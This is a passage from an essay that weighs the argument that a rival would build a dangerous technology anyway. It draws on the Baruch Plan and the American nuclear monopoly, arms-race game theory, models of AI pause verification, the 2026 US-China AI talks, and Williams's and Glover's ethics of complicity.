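| Early steps | Countries gradually disclose information and hand over plants | The authority surveys uranium supplies | Countries ban the making and use of atomic bombs |
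| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up once controls and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

### Why neither side would go first

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained the Soviet objection in a letter to the president. He wrote that the Soviets had only "two cards": the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the Soviet Union had. Baruch wanted the Soviets to show their uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bomber bases. The Americans could then have withdrawn from the plan after learning a great deal and giving up very little. The Soviets also had reason to fear that inspectors would find targets for an American attack.

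Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could detect a secret Soviet one. The United States had sent most of its army home after the war and was relying on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. American suspicion was justified, since Stalin's crash programme was already under way.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe a deeper problem that a compromise on the order of steps would not have removed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed where to strike the Soviet Union, and the Soviets would have seen that as a threat to their survival.

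The argument over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

The Soviet position shifted slightly. In October 1946, according to Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center), a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned in a letter that his country seemed to oppose any kind of verification. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

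On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption. The talks stayed deadlocked for nearly three more years (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

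### Whether any plan could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda, as the Soviets were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as less conflict over Europe or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

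Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The first remark suggests that no offer could have worked, but the second suggests that Stalin would have refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs. Holloway's documents show that Stalin followed the talks closely, but not that he wanted or expected an agreement, so they do not settle whether any offer could have worked.

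Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The available evidence supports the no-agreement premise for a treaty that depended on foreigners inspecting Stalin's Soviet Union. The support is weaker for an agreement that each side could have checked from outside, such as the ban on hydrogen bomb tests that Bundy later favoured.

The monopoly also made agreement harder. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two countries of equal strength could have identified a fair exchange more easily. The Americans had a large lead to give up, and the Soviets feared that any agreement would leave them permanently behind.

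### The bomb as pressure

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. But the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the weapon and conceded little, and the conference ended without agreement. By December, when Byrnes met the Soviets again in Moscow, he had decided that the bomb was not helping him, and he brought a plan for international control. The Soviets agreed there to set up the UN commission.

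The Soviet Union did retreat in Iran. Its troops stayed in the north past an agreed deadline in March 1946, and the United States backed Iran's complaint at the United Nations. The troops left by May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran's prime minister had also promised the Soviets an oil concession, which gave them another reason to leave.

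The clearest attempt at a nuclear threat came in 1948. In June Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin, and in July the United States sent about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain. Newspapers called them atomic bombers, but the planes had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs, and the bombs stayed in America. The blockade lasted another ten months, while British and American aircraft supplied the city. Fear of the bomb did not persuade the Soviets to reopen the roads, though it may have discouraged them from shooting at the supply planes.

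Communist governments also consolidated their hold on much of Eastern Europe during the monopoly. Wu concludes that the bomb's power made it "an unusable weapon" for influencing such changes. The monopoly may still have had an effect, since Stalin might have tried to take more without it.

### How few bombs there were

The American government later released the size of its early stockpile:

| Year | American atomic bombs | Events |
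|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Conferences in London and Moscow |
| 1946 | 9 | Crisis in Iran; Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | Deadlock at the United Nations |
| 1948 | 50 | Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | First Soviet test |

The United States could have done even less at short notice than these numbers imply. The early bombs were copies of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and a team of about forty people needed roughly two days to assemble each one. When officials reported on the stockpile to Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled. In 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

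The small number was one of the country's most important secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe list it among the facts that the Americans risked revealing by agreeing to international control. The American threat depended on keeping the number hidden, so it was hard to combine with an agreement that required disclosure.

In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But it did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. In 1947 the United States had only 13 bombs, which would have achieved much less.

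### Why the United States did not attack

The surest way to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb would have been to destroy its programme. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the bomb programme of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviets accepted international control, and some American officers favoured an attack.

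Truman's government rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a policy paper his advisers wrote in April 1950, concluded that such an attack would probably not force a surrender, that the Soviets could still overrun much of Europe, and that many Americans would find the attack morally repugnant. American intelligence also knew too little about the Soviet nuclear plants to be confident of destroying them. Before the monopoly ended, waiting had seemed fairly safe because analysts expected it to last until about 1953.

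### What studies of nuclear threats have found

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats that countries made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed countries succeeded about a fifth of the time, and countries without nuclear weapons a little under a third. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for making demands, because carrying out the threat would do the attacker so much harm that the opponent doubts it will follow through.

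Other researchers disagree. Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed countries and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear-armed countries tended to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons, a situation closer to the American position before 1949. The results differ partly because a country can win a crisis by keeping what it already has, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands to change the status quo.

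All such samples miss cases where a weaker country gives way before anyone threatens it, because there is no threat to record. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but nobody can observe those cases directly. The American monopoly also provides few cases for such studies and none for Kroenig's, since both sides in his crises had the bomb.

### The claim that an AI lead would set the rules

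Advocates of an American lead in AI expect it to bring much more influence than the nuclear monopoly did. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the better one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Anthropic estimated that the lead at the time of writing was "at least several months".

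Anthropic expects the larger lead to give democracies time to set the rules and norms for advanced AI and to make other countries want to join the leading side. It also expects the lead to give the United States leverage to win Beijing's cooperation and to reduce the pressure on American companies to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

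Setting rules for allies is different from setting them for a rival. The United States won its vote in the General Assembly by 40 to 6, but the Soviet Union still built its bomb. Similarly, an American lead in AI could shape the rules in countries that want American products but have little effect on the Chinese military.

But the United States has leverage today that it lacked in 1946. China wants American chips, and the United States could offer to sell more of them in return for cooperation. That leverage comes from making the chips, however, so the United States would have some of it even if its models were no better than China's.

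Anthropic also says that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe's suggestion about equal strength supports the opposite view. A weaker side may have more reason to seek a deal, but it also has more reason to fear one that would keep it weaker. In 1946 that fear seems to have mattered more to Stalin.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

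Some supporters of racing expect AI to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, in which case the rival's consent would not matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a modest lead would be enough. They imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but that does not mean it could dominate one at level 29.

Even a large lead in software might take time to become military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that armies will still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories have to build. A rival that saw itself falling behind might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

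Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even if an intelligence explosion created a much larger lead, a country would have a decisive advantage only if it controlled its AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. They do not consider any of these objections conclusive.

The American nuclear monopoly gives some support to doubts that a technological lead lets a country dominate its rivals. The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in destructive power that the Soviet Union could not match for four years, yet it did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. But one reason was that the United States had few bombs, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model in minutes and run as many copies as it has chips for. A leader in AI might therefore be able to use its advantage much sooner.

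### What is different from 1945

The lead that Anthropic hopes for is at most half as long as the American monopoly, but AI may improve more in one year than the atomic bomb did in four. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point after which further progress matters much less. A follower that reached the leader's old level might therefore still be at a serious disadvantage. This helps the leader prevent harms that depend on being ahead, such as conquest, but not those that a follower could cause with the older level of AI, such as an attack on a poorly defended power grid.

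The United States could do little with an atomic bomb except drop it or threaten to, but a country can use AI every day in its economy, research and defences. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security flaws in a month as their monthly average in 2025. Once users install the fixes, a later Chinese model cannot exploit those flaws. But Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster throughout its economy and security services.

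The American government owned the atomic bomb and kept its design secret, but Soviet spies obtained much of it. Private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to them around the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would stop a determined and well-equipped state. A rival that stole the leader's model would still need enough chips to run it.

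### How much of the rival's harm a lead prevents

For the Soviet bomb, k (the share of the rival's harm that being first prevents) is easy to overestimate because American nuclear weapons had two effects.

American weapons probably deterred the Soviet Union from using its own for decades after the monopoly ended. This deterrence counts towards k if the alternative is never to build a bomb, but it is not a benefit of being first, because an American arsenal completed in 1949 could have done the same.

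The four-year lead seems to have added little to the benefit of having an arsenal at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having an arsenal gave a k of 0.5 and having it first raised this to 0.55. In the first worked example, the rival builds with probability 0.8 and its version does 100 units of harm, so the lead would prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or 4 units. A country should not hurry if doing so adds more than 4 units to the harm from its own version.

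The monopoly could have prevented nearly all the harm from Soviet weapons only if the Soviets had agreed to stop, given in to threats or lost their programme in an attack. Stalin rejected the agreement he was offered, and threats did not stop his programme. An attack could have made k high, but it would have added a war, and perhaps millions of deaths, to w.

Someone who claims a high k for AI should therefore be able to say which of these a lead would make possible, and why it would work better on Beijing than it did on Moscow. Repairing software before the rival can attack it is a more modest use of a lead, but it doesn't require the rival's consent. It can reduce only the harms that the leader has time to prepare for.

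## Why the argument, used by everyone, produces a race

The rival can make the rival argument too. Beijing can point to American plans for a decisive lead just as Washington points to Chinese chip factories. If both governments act on the argument, each makes the other's commitment premise true:

1. Country A suspects that country B will build the technology, so A starts building it.
2. B has not decided what to do, but it sees A's programme and concludes that A is committed.
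3. B starts a programme of its own.
4. A discovers B's programme and takes it as proof that its suspicion was right.

By the end, each country's prediction that the other would build has come true, and they are in a race that neither wanted. But A has learned only about q, the chance that B builds if A builds too. A can no longer find out whether B would have stayed out if A had.

This can happen even if neither country has hostile aims. Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma, in which one country's effort to protect itself frightens another, whose response leaves both less safe. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Tests of what AI can do are also imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

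### Two games

Whether the two countries can escape depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would abstain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view of people who favour racing with a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a country would still race even if it knew its rival would hold back.

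In an assurance game, each country likes joint restraint best. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table is enough to produce one:

| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A should race only if B does, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to race. If that probability is x, A expects 4 × (1 − x) from holding back and 3 × (1 − x) + 2x from racing. Holding back is better when x is below one third.

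Suppose each country initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will race. Then a false newspaper report raises A's estimate to 40%, and A starts a programme. B sees this, raises its own estimate to 90%, and starts one too. Both now get 2 instead of 4, even though neither was racing when A read the report.

Fear makes this more likely. If being the only one to hold back were worth −10 instead of 0, perhaps because the rival would impose a permanent tyranny, A should race once x passed about 8%. A politician who describes defeat in frightening terms can therefore start a race even between countries that both prefer restraint.

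The rival argument fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival would never build, p and q are both zero, so building can't reduce harm in the inequality. Someone who would still want to build has another motive, such as medical cures or military dominance, and should defend that instead.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Starting from the assumptions that are supposed to justify racing, a decisive military advantage and well-informed governments, they argue that a country would have to survive three dangers before it could benefit from winning:

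- **War.** A nuclear power that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might hope to keep the war limited.
- **Loss of control.** The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would threaten its own country too.
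- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate people at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals could not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the assumption that they are well informed. The leader could hide the project, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals could believe they might still win, but then the leader can't be sure of winning.

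These dangers can turn the first table into the second. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. If the chance of disaster is 30%, it is worth only 2.8 on average, less than the 3 from joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the exact percentage means little. But they reject the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they think there are several separate routes to catastrophe. For example, someone who doubts that AI would turn against its makers might still fear a preventive war.

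Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if governments share their view of the dangers. A president who expects to keep control of the technology and thinks China would not dare to attack will still see a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments can therefore race because both underestimate the risks, even if an accurate estimate would have made both stop. But someone who defends racing by saying that superintelligence would defeat any army can't easily dismiss the fear that it would provoke an attack.

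### How to tell which game it is

The best evidence of whether a country is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game is what it does after it learns that its rival has stopped. The Manhattan Project continued after the Strasbourg discovery, so by then its leaders wanted the bomb for reasons other than Germany. The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme after the United States gave up its own, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But many Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating, so they may have been in an assurance game and wrongly believed that their rival hadn't stopped.

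A government that would stop if it could be sure its rival would too should also be willing to support ways to check, while one that hopes to race alone should try to avoid them. Refusing inspection doesn't prove that a government wants to race alone, though, because inspections can reveal military targets, as Stalin's government feared when it rejected the Baruch Plan.

A promise to stop if the other side stops is weaker evidence, because a government that hopes to race alone also has reason to make it. Such a promise might persuade the government's rival to slow down.

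The two countries may have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs in the second table and B has those in the first, B will race whatever A does, and A will race because B does. An American who sincerely prefers joint restraint could therefore be right to expect a race, but he would need evidence about what China wants, and China's chip programme doesn't provide it.

### How racing lowers safety

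Competition can also make the AI that each side builds more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

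To work out an example, suppose that skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n. At that level, the better chance of winning that a team gains by cutting safety slightly is exactly offset by the greater danger if it wins.
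- If everyone knows everyone's skill, the second-best team would cut its safety almost to zero to win. The best team can therefore afford only as much safety as its lead in skill, which averages 1/(n + 1).

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Average chance if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

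More teams make disaster more likely, and so does knowing who is ahead. Hostility matters even more. If two teams each thought the other's success only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to about 42% with full information, and from 50% to zero with none. In the inequality, believing that r is high leads a builder to take risks that raise w, so the comparison premise can weaken the case for building that it seems to support.

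The effect of information may differ in other models. Emery-Xu and co-authors (2024) compare countries' safety choices under different information about one another's capabilities. According to Gan, their central question is how risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. In the example above, even the smallest advantage wins the race, so a leader that sees a close rival has the strongest possible reason to cut corners.

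*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed amount of resources is spread over more companies, the industry puts more of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. Past a critical market size, companies race even though each expects a net loss from achieving AGI. That can be rational if a company would suffer as much from a catastrophe caused by a rival's AGI as from one caused by its own.

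In the model, limiting each company's resources always delays AGI, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

### What checking an agreement would cost

Gan examines how the cost of checking an agreement affects whether rivals would accept one, which bears on both parts of the no-agreement premise. In his example, two countries consider a 36-month pause during which both continue safety research. Each country's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

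| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

The countries can pay for monitoring. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, so that is how long the monitors have to catch it. Gan then finds the conditions for cooperation in three steps:

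1. **Deterrence.** With a 32% chance of discovery, a cheat can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. That is what it would get by complying, so a 32% chance is just enough.
2. **Price.** The monitoring needed for a 32% chance costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause.
3. **Consent.** Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring. Because 0.86 is less than that, both can accept.

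This balance changes during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. A country that cheats later has more computing power and catches up faster, so the monitors have less time and must work harder:

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Most that either country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
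| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could not begin. If a government took two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation would last until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the agreement also committed the follower to match the leader's safety research, and monitors could check this, cooperation could last until month 25.5.

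The main advantage of acting together is a longer pause. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. But a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, while two countries pausing together could continue for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7% if the first arrival ends the danger.

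Adequate monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the chance of discovery is 40%, a secret advance against a rival that complies is worth about 2.3, which is less than the 2.5 from complying. But racing is still the best response to a rival that races. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible, but each government still has to believe that the other will comply.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it probably wouldn't reassure that government's opponent, because a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan replaces the mild estimates of catastrophe behind the payoffs with his simulation's own higher ones, the leader at first prefers to stay paused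 even after catching a cheat, because a race would be so dangerous. With those estimates, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Countries that are more alike have a harder time reaching an agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up so quickly that no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost, though one could begin at half that cost. American export controls may therefore help make an agreement possible, but they also give China a reason to distrust the United States.

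The model leaves out the security risk of inspection, which was a major reason the Baruch Plan failed. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed Plan A, which Gan discusses, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and countries would train AI models only in audited facilities. A government might fear that inspections would help a rival steal its AI models or choose targets. Plan A's pause would also last five years, far longer than cooperation lasts in any version of the example.

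Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they think arms control has worked before under those conditions. But in 2026 the most capable models are commercial products, and companies use the same kinds of chips to train them and to serve customers. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre easily, but they would have more difficulty establishing what its owners were doing there.

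### Offers of joint restraint in 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argues that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said that week that he had discussed the need to slow AI.

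Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's request that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, and calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter did not offer to stop anything, and as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not asking for a slowdown now. Preparing first is reasonable if monitoring costs determine whether an agreement can last, because cheaper monitoring methods would have to exist before talks began. The letter is also evidence that many employees would prefer joint restraint, but they don't decide what their companies do.

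In September Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. The rest was conditional. A company in an assurance game would make such an offer, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make it too, without intending to keep it. The pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI made on their own are better evidence of an assurance game because the companies gave something up, though the pauses were short.

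Later in September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the Americans used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Trump was reluctant at the time to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

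The presidents met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had earlier said that regulation would help China to win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

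Critics can object that none of this can be checked. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the military promise would work. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two countries defined which decisions humans must make. The hydrogen bomb pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have been much easier to check.

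The incident channel is more practical but also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to share, and the channel might not last unless they could protect sensitive information in the reports.

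Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes talks harder. In Gan's model, too, closely matched rivals find agreement more difficult. But McGuire also thought that talking could help both governments understand the risks. If it did, they might change their minds about which game they were in, even without a treaty.

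Both governments kept competing throughout. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips two days before the Shenzhen summit began, and Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump applied a version of the rival argument to selling chips to China, saying, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

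The 2026 talks do not yet test the no-agreement premise, because neither government has publicly offered to limit what it builds. Agreement on a hotline and the absence of a pause are both weak evidence about whether they could agree to pause. A better test would be for the United States to propose a specific limit on training, with terms for how each side could check the other's compliance and how quickly it could resume if it found cheating. If China refused, the United States would have better evidence for the premise than it has now. The presidents are next expected to have a chance to discuss such an offer in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

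## Whether "it would happen anyway" excuses doing it

Someone could accept every factual premise of the rival argument and still doubt that building is right. Philosophers have mostly studied this question through smaller examples, in which one person takes a job or makes a sale that would otherwise go to someone else. In these examples, "it would happen anyway" may mean that the other person would do more harm, which is a reason to act, or only that refusing would change nothing, which is at most an excuse.

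### George the chemist

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain of relying on his wife's wages is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research faster.

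A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say that George should obviously accept. Refusing would make things worse for his family and probably for the weapons' future victims.

Williams thought this answer was wrong. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On that view, George's duty to work on weapons depends on other people's plans, and it might disappear if the zealous chemist lost interest in them. But George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the things his life is about. Williams argued that asking him to drop it whenever other people's plans change the calculation separates his actions from his convictions, and so attacks his integrity.

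Critics can reply that George is just squeamish and is keeping his hands clean while others suffer the consequences. Williams answered that this treats George's reluctance as only an unpleasant feeling. To George it expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, and calling his reluctance self-indulgent does not show that he is mistaken.

This leaves open how much harm George may allow for the sake of his integrity, though Williams thought there was a limit. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller named Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. A builder who could prevent a massacre by going first may be closer to Jim's position than to George's.

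### An arms exporter's excuse

Suppose a government that shoots protesters orders 10,000 rifles. An exporter says that if it refuses, a foreign competitor will deliver identical rifles in the same month at the same price. Assume this is true.

Williams's argument gives a reason to refuse to an exporter who has long opposed arming such governments, but not to one who has happily sold to anybody for thirty years. This is awkward, because the second exporter seems to need a reason to stop at least as much as the first.

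Jonathan Glover discussed a similar case, British arms sales to South Africa, in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He noticed that the same excuse would cover much worse things, since somebody can always be found to work as a torturer. But he thought the excuse was surprisingly hard to refute, especially for people who judge acts by their consequences.

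Glover separated the claim that an act makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none. To attack the first, he imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. He called this the principle of divisibility.

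If 100 exporters each sold the government 100 rifles, and nobody would replace a cancelled shipment, each would be responsible for a hundredth of the resulting harm. But the principle does not apply to our exporter, because the competitor would replace all 10,000 rifles.

People often respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover did not think this helped, because a full description of the exporter's act includes the fact that a competitor would sell the rifles if the exporter didn't. Asking what would happen if everyone sold rifles *in that situation* gives the same answer as before. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country did so might be destroyed if no other country does.

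### Effects on other people's conduct

Glover thought the excuse more often fails because of side effects. A chemist who turns down weapons research can look for useful work instead, which the other candidates might not have chosen. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects depend on people knowing why he refused. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos could have little such effect at the time, because he had agreed to give a personal reason for leaving.

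A chemist who takes the job planning to work slowly would have to deceive his employer for years. Glover worried that the chemist might become deceitful in the rest of his life too, or come to despise himself.

Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. Similarly, an exporter's refusal might encourage a second company to refuse and eventually make an embargo possible, while a sale might lead other companies to conclude that restraint is pointless. It is hard to predict where such a spiral would start or how far it would go.

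Side effects do not always defeat the excuse. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He thought we should accept the excuse in such cases. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world but not through me, because it puts too much weight on one's own moral purity. He also thought Williams had exaggerated the threat to integrity. Someone who is revolted by animal experiments can consider their medical value and decide that the revulsion was excessive, without losing integrity.

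Glover added that people who accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it. The worry, according to course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2021), is that if the idea became popular, people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. This is a problem for the rival argument because politicians and executives usually make it in public.

### What two builders do together

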